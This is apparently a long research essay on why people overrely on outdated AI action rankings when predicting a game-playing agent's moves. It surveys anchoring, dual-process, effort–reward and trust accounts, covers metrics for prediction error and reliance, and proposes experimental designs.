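Agents that control robots or play video games can often repeat their last move, which an agent playing a board game can't do. Some hold each action for several steps, which *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls action persistence. During those steps the agent repeats the action whatever the new state is, so predicting the same action again is always correct. By the time the agent makes its next choice, the state has been changing for several steps since the last ranking.

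An agent that held each action for longer would be easier to predict between choices, but it may perform worse. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an agent free to choose at every step can always copy one that holds its actions, so holding them can't raise the best achievable result.

Rankings can also change because the agent changes. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that were still learning, including some that played Atari games, and found that the top-ranked action changed in a large fraction of states within a handful of learning updates. An old list for such an agent could be wrong even if the same position came up again. Agent Blue wasn't learning during the games, so this can't explain its outdated lists. The churn results also don't show how fast a fixed agent's ranking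 changes from one move to the next, which matters most here.

Research on explanations for changing models gives some idea of how much the rate can vary. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that an explanation of which inputs mattered to a prediction may become invalid after a single model update. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) measured the decline for explanations that tell someone what would have to change to get a different outcome. They generated the explanations and kept them fixed while updating the model with 2,000 new data points.

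By the end of the experiment, the share of explanations that were still valid ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the model and on how the data changed. The explanations were all the same age and came from a method meant to withstand changes to the model. The data were synthetic and the experiment involved no users, so it can't show whether people would have noticed which explanations were no longer valid.

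## Why do people follow a ranking that no longer fits?

The outdated list appears next to the current board, so a viewer could notice the mismatch. Yet at Move 9 of the first game, more of the people who had the list chose a square from it than chose the correct one. They may have stuck too closely to what they saw first, or taken a mental shortcut. They may have known facts about Blue without being able to work out its moves. They may also have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, or had good reason to trust the list.

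More than one of these explanations can be true. The evidence for each is indirect, because Hamid and colleagues didn't design their experiment to tell them apart, and most of the other relevant experiments had people take an AI system's advice rather than predict what it would do.

### Anchoring on a number

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number had no bearing on the question, but the 55-point difference between anchors still shifted estimates by 20 points,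 about 36% of that difference.

The usual account is that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it towards a sensible answer and stop too soon. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found stronger anchoring when people saw the anchor before the information they needed for their estimate than when they saw it after. The effect size in the paper doesn't match its averages, so the direction of the result is safer to use than the size. In the board game, the list appears before the opponent's reply, which is the order that produced more anchoring.

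Recent studies have looked for the same effect in decisions made with AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, participants made one estimate alone and another while seeing the AI's estimate. The study measured anchoring as how far they moved, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the AI's. Someone who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 points, which gives 0.25. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how close people's final estimates of sale prices were to the AI's. The estimates tended to be closer when people also saw a SHAP explanation, which attributes part of the AI's estimate to each input.

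Neither measure separates anchoring from sensible agreement. A person who moves towards the AI's answer because the AI is usually right gets the same score as one who is anchored by the number. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using numbers from a spun wheel, which nobody had reason to trust. Although the term is popular, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that few studies have directly investigated how specific human biases affect decisions made with AI.

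### First impressions of a system

Some researchers use "anchoring" for the lasting effect of a first impression. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, built a tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. Participants used it to check whether people in a kitchen were following a set of rules. Checking some rules showed them what the tool recognised well, while checking others exposed its mistakes. Everyone checked the same rules, but some participants saw the tool's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first. Only some participants in each group were given explanations.

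People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors because they accepted its answers too readily, but they also judged its abilities more accurately. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated the tool.

This resembles the result to be explained, since better understanding again went with worse performance. But the cause can't be quite the same, because both of Hamid and colleagues' groups watched the same three games in the same order and so saw Blue's good and bad moves at the same points. First impressions could explain the difference only if the list made Blue look more capable from the start. That isn't impossible, but the group with the list was also much more likely to write that Blue ignores its opponent, which is an unflattering impression.

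### Can a list of squares be an anchor?

Following a ranking that no longer fits is probably not anchoring in the strict sense. According to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, people usually adjust from an anchor when they are predicting a number. A viewer of the board game predicts a square, and there is no halfway answer between E2 and H4. A list can narrow the options a viewer considers, and some researchers call that anchoring too. Hamid and colleagues mention anchoring when they review the work of Nourani and colleagues, but they describe their own result as overreliance.

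A viewer could still anchor on the scores. In the invented position from the first section, E2 was listed at 0.30, and Red's threat lowered its value to −0.60. The block at H4 was worth −0.05. Suppose a viewer judges H4 correctly but starts from the printed 0.30 when judging E2. To prefer H4, they have to lower their estimate of E2 by more than 0.35, which is about 39% of the full 0.90 drop.

If the old score kept 36% of its pull, as the numbers on the wheel did, the viewer would put E2 at about −0.28 and still choose the block. So anchoring of that strength wouldn't cause the mistake here, though it could where the new scores are closer together. The comparison is loose, because people know far more about tic-tac-toe than about United Nations membership. Researchers could test for anchoring directly by asking viewers to estimate a listed square's new score after the opponent's reply.

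A narrowed search also would not explain everything that happened at Move 9, because about half of the people with the list named neither a listed square nor F3.

### A shortcut in place of a comparison

Hamid and colleagues offer two interpretations of their own. One draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two ways, often called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic and based on simple rules, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. Because deliberate thinking is tiring, people mostly rely on System 1, and many of their judgments mix the two.

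On this reading, the top-five list looked like expert information and seemed to be enough. People who had it could feel their answer was well founded without comparing Blue's earlier scores or looking for threats.

Research on other explanations gives this some support. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes people who take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is capable, without examining the explanation itself. It also cites a study in which both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers, which is relevant because the list printed exact scores. Interventions that force people to reflect have also reduced overreliance on AI advice.

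But the participants weren't under time pressure, and they had to write down a reason for every prediction in as much detail as possible. People can invent a reason after choosing on instinct, but the requirement should have encouraged at least some deliberate thought.

The bigger difficulty for dual-process theory is that most people without the list got Move 9 right, although Hamid and colleagues describe it as the hardest of the 17 moves to predict. Most of these people probably looked at the board and saw a square that Blue needed to block, rather than comparing Blue's earlier scores. If so, they used a shortcut too, and it was a better one. The people with the list would then have gone wrong because the screen drew them to a worse shortcut, and dual-process theory explains little about which shortcut people choose.

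### Knowing facts about the agent without being able to imitate it

The other interpretation distinguishes declarative knowledge, which is facts a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. Knowing that New York is north of Miami is declarative, and knowing how to drive from one to the other is procedural. People often learn the facts first and develop the skill from them with practice.

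The concept score rewards true statements about Blue, so it measures declarative knowledge. To predict Blue's move, a viewer has to evaluate a new position roughly as Blue would. Hamid and colleagues suggest that the redesign taught people facts but gave them no way to practise using those facts.

This explains why concept scores could rise without any improvement in prediction. It doesn't explain why predictions would get worse, because both groups lacked the same skill. If the small difference in average error was due to chance, it needs no further explanation, but the large difference in correct answers at Move 9 is harder to attribute to chance.

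A viewer who can't work out Blue's new scores may use the list instead, reasoning that Blue picks high-scoring squares, that the list shows the high-scoring squares, and that Blue will therefore pick one of them. The conclusion follows, and the first premise describes Blue fairly, but the second is out of date. If people reason this way, the true statement that earned them points would also lead them to the wrong square. People who wrote that Blue picks high scores should then have chosen outdated squares more often than other people with the same list. Hamid and colleagues have the data to check this.

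If the problem is a missing skill, predictions should also improve with practice. Participants saw Blue's actual move after each of their 17 predictions. When Hamid and colleagues pooled the two groups, errors didn't vary detectably across those predictions (p = .9429), so there is no sign of a large improvement. These results could hide a modest gain, because there were few attempts and some moves were probably easier to predict than others. We also can't infer much from them about longer practice.

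### Weighing effort against reward

Following an AI system can also be a choice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh, consciously or not, the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without doing either.

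They tested this with 731 online participants in five studies. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits and had to pick the real one after a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted path or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

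| Comparison | More overreliance with | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy or medium maze, suggestion only | Medium maze | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted path or suggestion only, easy maze | No clear difference | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path or suggestion only, medium maze | No clear difference | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or suggestion only, hard maze | Suggestion only | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
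| Highlighted path or written directions, hard maze | Written directions | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze, hard maze | 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These differences appear to be in log odds, a scale that statistical models often use for yes-or-no outcomes, not in percentage points. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without a highlighted path as with one, and about 2.5 times as high when a correct answer earned 1 cent instead of 50.

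In a smaller exploratory study, the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and overreliance averaged 0%. Only 15 people saw that version, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but it fits the idea that people reject a wrong answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

Another study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants could solve a maze for 100 credits without an explanation, or accept fewer credits to also get the AI's route. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In a medium maze, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so these sums were tiny.

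Some results fit this account less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes, but it didn't clearly help. They also expected its effect in hard mazes to depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thought, as measured by a questionnaire, but they found no clear sign of this. That result also fits poorly with an account based on mental shortcuts. Before the maze studies, they tried a reading task based on Wikipedia and stopped early when the effects looked small. They suspect that the hard version was too easy because people could skim the text for keywords.

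### Copying a list is different from accepting advice

The effect of rewards is the maze result that applies best here. Hamid and colleagues' participants watched games that their predictions couldn't change, so they may have seen little reason to put in extra work. Using the list only in quiet positions takes extra work, because the viewer has to study the board every time to tell whether the position is quiet.

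The results about explanations apply less well here. In the maze, a highlighted path made the AI's answer easier to check, because a route through a wall is visibly wrong. The top-five list contains no such visible mistake. It makes Blue's previous preferences easy to read but doesn't show that they no longer apply, so it makes copying easier without making checking easier. The reasoning that led Vasconcelos and colleagues to expect less overreliance with a highlighted path should lead a designer to expect more with a prominent list.

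Easily checked explanations may be rare outside mazes too. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do by hand.

The tasks also differ in what a person is deciding. Maze participants decide whether the suggested exit is right, and the layout of the maze determines the answer. Viewers of the board game predict what Blue will do, which may be a bad move. A viewer who thinks Blue makes poor choices can still expect it to pick a listed square, even after seeing that the square is now a bad option.

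### What if following the list was reasonable?

Collins argues that "anchoring bias" is often the wrong name for following AI advice. His example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. They then reversed eight of its 36 predictions in the test, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers given 25 seconds per prediction disagreed with the reversed suggestions more often than workers given less time, which the researchers took as evidence that extra time reduces anchoring.

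Collins points out that the result was barely significant. His main objection is that workers had good reason to follow the AI if they believed the researchers. He would treat the AI's suggestion as a prior, a starting belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. He also notes that counting disagreements can't show whether people started from the suggestion and adjusted, or followed it unless they saw a clear reason not to. In a second experiment by the same researchers, every change that made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions also made them less likely to follow right ones.

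Nobody told the viewers of the board game that the list would predict the next move, but experience could have suggested it. By Move 9 of the first game Blue had moved four times, so viewers had had three chances to compare a list with the move that followed. Suppose the list had contained the right square each time. A standard rule for estimating a rate from a few trials adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives 4/5, or 80%. With the invented errors from the previous section, the list must contain good candidates more than 85% of the time before following it helps a fairly good player. A viewer who followed the list on this evidence would be trusting it slightly too much, and three moves are too few to find that out.

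The board is the main evidence against this account. Most people without the list found F3, so the board showed the information they needed, and people with the list saw the same board. Trusting the list was reasonable only if they had a reason to disregard that information, such as a belief that Blue ignores its opponent.

Participants may also have misunderstood the display. It was called "Top 5 Moves", which they could have taken to mean the moves Blue was considering next. The tutorial covered the explanations, which makes this less likely, but researchers could find out by asking participants which position the scores came from.

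Collins also argues that people more often make the opposite mistake, departing too far from good advice. Something similar may have happened here in quiet positions. At Move 6 of Game 2, G2 was still a strong option, but people with the list were only slightly more likely to choose it. The same viewers may have relied on the list too much at some moves and too little at others.

### How to tell the explanations apart

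The closest equivalent of the rigged wheel would be a list of five randomly chosen squares, which the researchers tell viewers is random. If viewers still chose those squares more often than people with no list did, the cause would have to be anchoring or the way a display draws attention. If they ignored the random list but followed the real one, the cause would be their beliefs about the real list.

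Three other changes to the experiment should have different effects depending on why people follow the list. The table shows the expected effects when the position has changed and the list is out of date. These are predictions based on the proposed causes, not results.

| Likely cause | Higher pay for accurate predictions | A notice that the position has changed | More practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
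| Anchoring | Little change | Some copying remains | Little change |
| Mental shortcut | Less copying if pay prompts careful thought | Less copying | A better shortcut may replace the list |
| Missing skill | Little change | Less copying, but few extra correct answers | More correct answers |
| Effort not worth the reward | Less copying | Less copying, because checking takes less work | Less copying as checking gets easier |
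| Reasonable trust in the list | Little change | Copying nearly stops | Trust comes to match how often the list works |

Pay alone wouldn't show whether people are using a mental shortcut or choosing to save effort. The two explanations are closely related, because the theory that people weigh effort against reward is partly a theory of when they take shortcuts.

The wording of a notice would matter. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a trade article, reports that people still show substantial anchoring after being told about the effect and instructed to ignore the anchor. A notice that Red has just created a threat could work even where a general warning about human judgment fails, because it gives the viewer a new fact about the game. If most viewers found the right square after seeing the notice, they had the skill to predict Blue and had been missing the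 change.

Response times would help only if compared at the same move, because a fast answer might mean that a viewer copied without thinking or that Blue had an obvious win. If people who chose outdated squares answered faster than people who chose other wrong squares in the same position, that would point to a shortcut or an attempt to save effort.

Eye tracking could show whether viewers looked at the threat. Someone who never looked at Red's pieces after the reply didn't check the position. If viewers studied those pieces and still chose a listed square, they must have gone wrong later, perhaps by anchoring on the old score or assuming that Blue wouldn't block.

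Some of this needs no new participants, because Hamid and colleagues already have a written reason and a confidence rating for each prediction. At Move 9, ten people chose listed squares, and their reasons could show how many of them mentioned the list. Another 17 named some other wrong square, and their reasons could show how many had noticed Red's threat but expected Blue to ignore it.

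## How do user studies measure prediction accuracy and overreliance?

Testing these explanations requires measuring how far off a prediction was and how much the list influenced it. Accuracy is easier to measure because the prediction can be compared with the agent's own scores. Reliance is harder because a viewer who names a listed square may have found it without the list.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring fails

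A viewer who guesses at random on an empty board of 36 squares has about a 3% chance of predicting the agent's next move. (Koujalgi and colleagues also give a figure of 144 options, but it multiplies the board's nine columns and four rows by the four pieces needed to win.) Koujalgi and colleagues mention a version of the video game StarCraft with about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. As the number of options grows, exact predictions become so rare that almost everyone scores zero, which researchers call a *floor effect*. The opposite is a *ceiling effect*, where almost everyone gets the answer right.

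Both effects make it hard to compare displays. Koujalgi and colleagues split their 86 participants into eight groups with different combinations of explanations. Only ten people got the first of their four predictions exactly right, and only three got each of the next two, so at least five groups must have had no correct answers on each of those two. Even if one group's display was better, right-or-wrong scoring had almost no chance of showing it.

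A small number of options doesn't guarantee better data. In Four Towers, where the agent has only four choices, Koujalgi and colleagues still found many decisions that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong. Some floors, where nearly everyone is wrong, come from scoring that gives no credit for a good second choice. Others come from the predictions themselves, for example when most people name the same bad move. Partial credit should remove the first kind of floor but not the second.

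### Giving credit for near misses

Prediction error, the measure that Hamid and colleagues used, is the absolute value of a quantity that Koujalgi and colleagues call *loss in value*:

*loss in value = V(move made) − V(move predicted)*

If the agent always plays its highest-scoring square, this loss is never negative and the two measures agree. But Blue sometimes plays a lower-scoring square. If it plays a square worth 0.10 when the best one is worth 0.30, a viewer who predicted the best one has a loss of −0.20, which would cancel out a mistake of 0.20 elsewhere. Taking the absolute value prevents this, but it also counts the agent's randomness as the viewer's error.

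In the board game, a loss of 0.20 has a plain meaning: the predicted move was 20 percentage points worse on the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Other agents' scores may have no such interpretation, and then it may be easier to use *loss in rank*:

*loss in rank = R(move predicted) − R(move made)*

R is a move's position in the agent's ranking, where 1 is the best. Koujalgi and colleagues print the subtraction in the reverse order, which would give −1 for a second-best guess, but their worked example gives 1.

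*Graded loss in rank* sorts these losses into a few bins:

*graded loss = D(loss in rank)*

D can be any rule that assigns the bins. Koujalgi and colleagues used American school grades. When the agent plays its top choice, a guess among its four best squares earns an A, the next four earn a B, and so on down to an F for anything ranked 17th or lower. Grades make charts easier to read, but they separate the 4th and 5th squares while giving the 17th and 36th the same F. They can also replace a floor effect with a ceiling effect. In the 86-person study, scores for the second and third predictions clustered near the bottom under right-or-wrong scoring but near the top under grades, because so many of the wrong answers were squares the agent ranked highly.

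The table applies these measures to four wrong guesses. The first two use the scores given earlier from Koujalgi and colleagues. The missed block uses the invented position in which Blue has to play E3, which is worth 0.90, while every other square is worth about −0.90.

| Guess | Loss in value | Loss in rank | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best square in a close decision | 0.0109 | 1 | A |
| Second-best square in a clearer decision | 0.0427 | 1 | A |
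| Missed block, naming the second-ranked square (−0.89) | 1.79 | 1 | A |
| Missed block, naming the 20th-ranked square (−0.91) | 1.81 | 19 | F |

Ranks are a poor measure of prediction accuracy when a viewer misses a move needed to block an immediate defeat. Naming the second-ranked square earns the viewer an A, even though playing there loses the game just as surely as playing the 20th. Outdated lists do much of their harm in such positions, so a study of overreliance that used only ranks or grades could miss that harm entirely.

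Loss in value has the opposite weakness. One missed block adds as much error as about 160 second-best guesses in the close decision, so a few decisive positions can dominate a participant's average. Researchers can report each position separately, or they can divide each loss by the average loss from a random legal guess in the same position, so that a result of 1 means the participant did no better than chance.

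Blue gives its lowest scores to occupied squares, so a viewer who misreads a coordinate and predicts one of them gets a very large error. An interface can prevent this by rejecting predictions of illegal moves.

### Comparing a group's votes with the agent's ranking

*Modified rank-biased overlap* scores a group's predictions together. The researcher counts each prediction as a vote and ranks the squares that received votes from most to fewest. The score measures how closely this ranking matches the agent's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the best possible match.

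The calculation compares the top of the two lists at each depth *n*. Let *A(n)* be the number of squares that appear in the first *n* places of both lists, divided by either *n* or the length of the shorter list, whichever is smaller. If the agent's ranking has *k* squares, then

*score = A(k)·pᵏ + (1 − p)·Σ A(n)·pⁿ⁻¹*, summed from n = 1 to k.

The researcher chooses *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink down the list. At *p* = 0.9, the overlaps at depths 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.081.

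Suppose a group gives most of its votes to the agent's best square and the rest to its third-best. The lists agree at depth 1. At depth 2 they share one of two squares, so A(2) is 0.5. From depth 3 onwards, both of the group's squares are in the agent's list and A(n) is 1. Depth 2 has a weight of 0.09, and half of that is subtracted from 1 to give a score of 0.955. Koujalgi and colleagues report this score for a group that voted this way.

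The standard version of the measure always divides by *n*, which penalises a group for agreeing. If everyone names the right square, the group's list has only one entry, so its overlap with the agent's list falls to 1/2 at depth 2 and 1/3 at depth 3. Koujalgi and colleagues found that a group with only correct predictions scored 0.57 on the standard version, while the group that gave some votes to the third-best square scored 0.65. Their modified version gives the unanimous group a score of 1.

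The measure still doesn't account for the size of a majority. A group of 11 that splits 10 to 1 gets the same score as one that splits 6 to 5, as long as the squares come in the same order. It also produces only one number per group, so it doesn't show how much people vary, and ordinary statistical tests can't be used. Asking each viewer to rank several squares would solve this by giving each person a score. Researchers could then also check whether each viewer's ranking is closer to the outdated list or to the agent's new ranking.

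### What the agent has to provide

All of these measures except right-or-wrong scoring require more information than the agent's chosen move. Blue's network scores all 36 squares in one pass, which makes every measure easy to calculate. Some agents score one proposed action at a time. A researcher can then calculate the loss in value by scoring only the action the agent took and the one the viewer predicted, but must score every action to get a full ranking. If an agent outputs only its choice, the researcher can only score predictions as right or wrong, unless they decide which actions count as similar.

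Decisions about which moves to group together can be arbitrary. Koujalgi and colleagues give the example of basketball, where one researcher might group all jump shots because they look alike, while another might group a short jump shot with a dunk because both are worth two points. Using the agent's scores avoids this choice, but researchers must then accept those scores as the measure of which moves are similar.

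Researchers should choose their main measure before they collect data, because those who try several will sometimes find a difference by chance. Koujalgi and colleagues found no significant differences without partial credit and only one with it. For outdated lists, prediction error is the best main measure because it reflects how serious it is to miss a threat. Right-or-wrong results are still worth reporting beside it.

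### Did the viewer use the list?

When Hamid and colleagues counted matches with the list, a participant who named several squares, at least one of them listed, earned one match divided by the number of squares named. Half a match seems fair for someone who named one listed and one unlisted square, but someone who named two listed squares also earned only half. Dividing the number of listed squares by the number named would give the second person a full match.

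A bigger problem is that people tend to choose good moves whether or not they see the list, which is probably why the group that never saw it still matched it a quarter of the time. If 25 of 100 viewers would name a listed square unaided and 30 do so with the list on screen, the net increase is five, but the answers don't show which people the list influenced. Even those people may not have overrelied on it, because following the list in a quiet position can improve a prediction.

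Hamid and colleagues also counted how often participants mentioned the explanations in their written answers. Pairs of researchers first labelled at least a fifth of the answers independently and agreed at least 80% of the time, so the labels are reasonably consistent. But participants can copy from the list without writing that they did, or mention a chart that had no effect on their choice.

A questionnaire would also be a poor way to find out who relied on a list. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a correlation of .425 with how often they followed its recommendations and .26 with how often they used its explanations. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in following recommendations and about 7% in using explanations.

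A researcher can also ask for a prediction, show the list, and then let the viewer change the answer. Each person's first answer is their baseline, so a switch from H4 to a listed square is good evidence that the list influenced them. This is the usual approach in research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed had people decide before and after seeing the AI's answer.

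But making a prediction first can change how people use what they see next. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people made their best AI-assisted decisions when they had to decide alone first. The two-step method may therefore reduce the overreliance it is supposed to measure. It also reverses the order in the board game, where the list is already on screen when the viewer starts to think.

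### Borrowing measures from research on AI advice

Like the maze studies, studies of AI advice often measure overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. This measure can count people whom the suggestion didn't influence. Suppose 100 people answer a question and then receive a wrong suggestion. Thirty had already chosen the suggested answer, 50 had the right answer, and 20 had some other wrong answer. If ten of the 50 switch to the suggestion and nobody else changes, 40 people end up agreeing with it. The overreliance rate is then 40%, even though the suggestion changed only ten answers.

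Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of measures in 2023 that count only people whose first answer and the advice differ in correctness. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the studies in their review use them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that amount to the following:

*relative AI reliance = switched to right advice / (switched to right advice + stayed wrong despite it)*

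*relative self-reliance = stayed right despite wrong advice / (stayed right despite it + switched to wrong advice)*

In the example, 40 of the 50 people who began with the right answer kept it, so relative self-reliance is 80%. Both measures are needed because someone who ignores all advice gets 100% for self-reliance and 0% for AI reliance, while someone who accepts all of it gets the reverse.

The board game has no right or wrong advice, but a researcher can check whether the old list still contains a good candidate. Suppose it does in one position, where 40 viewers first make a poor prediction and ten of them switch to a good listed square after seeing the list. Their relative reliance on the list is 25%. In another position, the list is outdated. If 60 viewers find the necessary block unaided and 45 of them keep that prediction after seeing the list, their relative self-reliance is 75%.

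These percentages miss some of the harm. If a viewer's first prediction has an error of 0.10 and the list leads them to one with an error of 0.60, the viewer may count as wrong both times and so be left out of the self-reliance measure. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used measures of appropriate reliance in tasks with a fixed right answer, where people accept or reject the advice. Predictions can be wrong by different amounts, so the change in prediction error after viewers see the list is more informative.

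Averages across all cases can also mislead, because an AI that is usually right can raise them by getting people to follow it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations did not detectably help people tell good advice from bad. Their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387). In one of the comparisons, people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

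Studies need to report the benefits of explanations as well as the harms. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 studies that measured over-reliance and only eight that measured under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* sets a better standard by hypothesizing that explanations given when trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. A study of the top-five list should likewise compare what people gain in quiet positions with what they lose after the game changes.

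### A design that would identify the effect

Across positions, the experiment would independently vary whether viewers see the top-five list and whether the list is still valid or outdated, while keeping everything else on the screen the same. To test the effect of having a ranking at all, and not just a prominent one, the researchers would also have to stop viewers from finding the five squares in the charts.

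Researchers would choose the positions from the agent's scores before recruiting anyone. For each position, they would check the agent's scores for the squares left on the old list after the opponent's reply. A list might count as valid if at least one remaining square scores within 0.05 of the agent's best move, and as outdated if all of them score at least 0.40 below it. These thresholds are invented, but setting some in advance would stop researchers from seeing where people did badly and then deciding which lists were outdated.

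Researchers could use a pilot group without the list to identify and remove positions that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, because a valid list can't help much when people already know the answer and an outdated one can't do much harm when they would have missed the right move anyway. They should also keep the agent's noise setting the same throughout.

Each position should appear with the list for half of the participants and without it for the other half. Ideally, each participant would see some positions of every kind, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in skill. But someone who learns about Blue from the list may still use that knowledge when the list is gone. Researchers could avoid this by always giving the list to one group and never to the other, but they would need more participants.

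If half of the lists are outdated and viewers see the agent's move after every prediction, they may learn to distrust lists they would have trusted in an ordinary game. The share of outdated lists should therefore be similar to that in real play, or researchers should vary it deliberately.

With this design, overreliance has a direct measure:

*overreliance = average error with the list − average error without it, in outdated positions*

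*gain = average error without the list − average error with it, in valid positions*

Here are some invented results:

| Position | Error without the list | Error with the list | Effect of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| List still valid | 0.08 | 0.05 | Gain of 0.03 |
| List outdated | 0.15 | 0.27 | Overreliance of 0.12 |

If a quarter of positions are outdated, the average error is 0.0975 without the list and 0.105 with it. The difference is only 0.0075 because the list helps in most positions but does considerable harm in the others. If a study reported only the averages, readers might conclude that the list hardly matters. With these figures, the list improves predictions overall if fewer than 20% of positions are outdated and worsens them if more are.

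The researchers should report both effects, not just the difference between them. The list increases error by 0.12 in outdated positions and reduces it by 0.03 in valid ones, a difference of 0.15. But a list that reduced error by 0.05 in outdated positions and by 0.20 in valid ones would produce the same difference while making predictions more accurate in both.

The list could also add error by distracting people, so the researchers should check how often people chose listed squares. Suppose 10% of predictions in outdated positions match the list when it is hidden and 30% do when it is visible. If each additional match adds 0.55 to the error, copying accounts for 0.11 of the 0.12 in added error. If the match rate hardly changes, the list probably adds error in some other way, and "overreliance" would be the wrong name for the effect.

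### Allowing for differences between people and positions

Some people read the board better than others, and some positions are harder. A mixed-effects model can estimate the effect of the list while allowing for both:

*error = a + b·list + c·outdated + d·(list × outdated) + person + position + noise*

"List" is 1 when the list is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and "outdated" is 1 when the list is outdated and 0 when it is valid. The "person" and "position" terms account for each viewer's general skill and each position's difficulty. In the example, *a* is 0.08, *b* is −0.03, *c* is 0.07 and *d* is 0.15, so the gain is −*b*, or 0.03, and overreliance is *b* + *d*, or 0.12. The model should also let the effect of the list vary across people and positions.

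Ignoring the variation between positions can make a result look much more certain than it is. Suppose the harm from an outdated list has a standard deviation of 0.15 across positions. With only three outdated positions, the margin of error on the average harm is at least ±0.17, however many people take part, which is too wide to detect overreliance of 0.12. With 24 positions, the margin falls to about ±0.06. Once a study has enough participants to measure each position well, adding positions improves precision more than recruiting more people.

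Prediction errors also tend to be lopsided, with many near zero and a few very large. In their analysis of Four Towers, Koujalgi and colleagues found that losses in value were not normally distributed, so they used a test that doesn't assume normality. In the crossed design, researchers could check the model by repeatedly shuffling the labels for which predictions were made with the list, using the same procedure that originally assigned the list. If shuffled labels often produce an effect as large as the observed one, the result could easily be due to chance.

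### When predictions have no consequences

Even a well-designed prediction experiment may not show how people would use the list in practice. A *proxy task* stands in for the task researchers care about. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction task was a proxy because participants' predictions had no effect on the game.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether a proxy task gives the same answers as a real decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Most of this second group saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation, while smaller groups had only the recommendation or no AI.

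The explanations either showed four photographs of meals that the AI identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. People who saw explanations got one form for half of the photographs and the other form for the rest.

| Result | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
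| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Not a comparable measure | 63% with similar meals, 48% with ingredients |

The proxy task would have misled a designer about which explanation people prefer. It also did not reveal the most important difference, that people deciding for themselves caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists. These people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, so a designer who went by their opinions would have chosen the worse option. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

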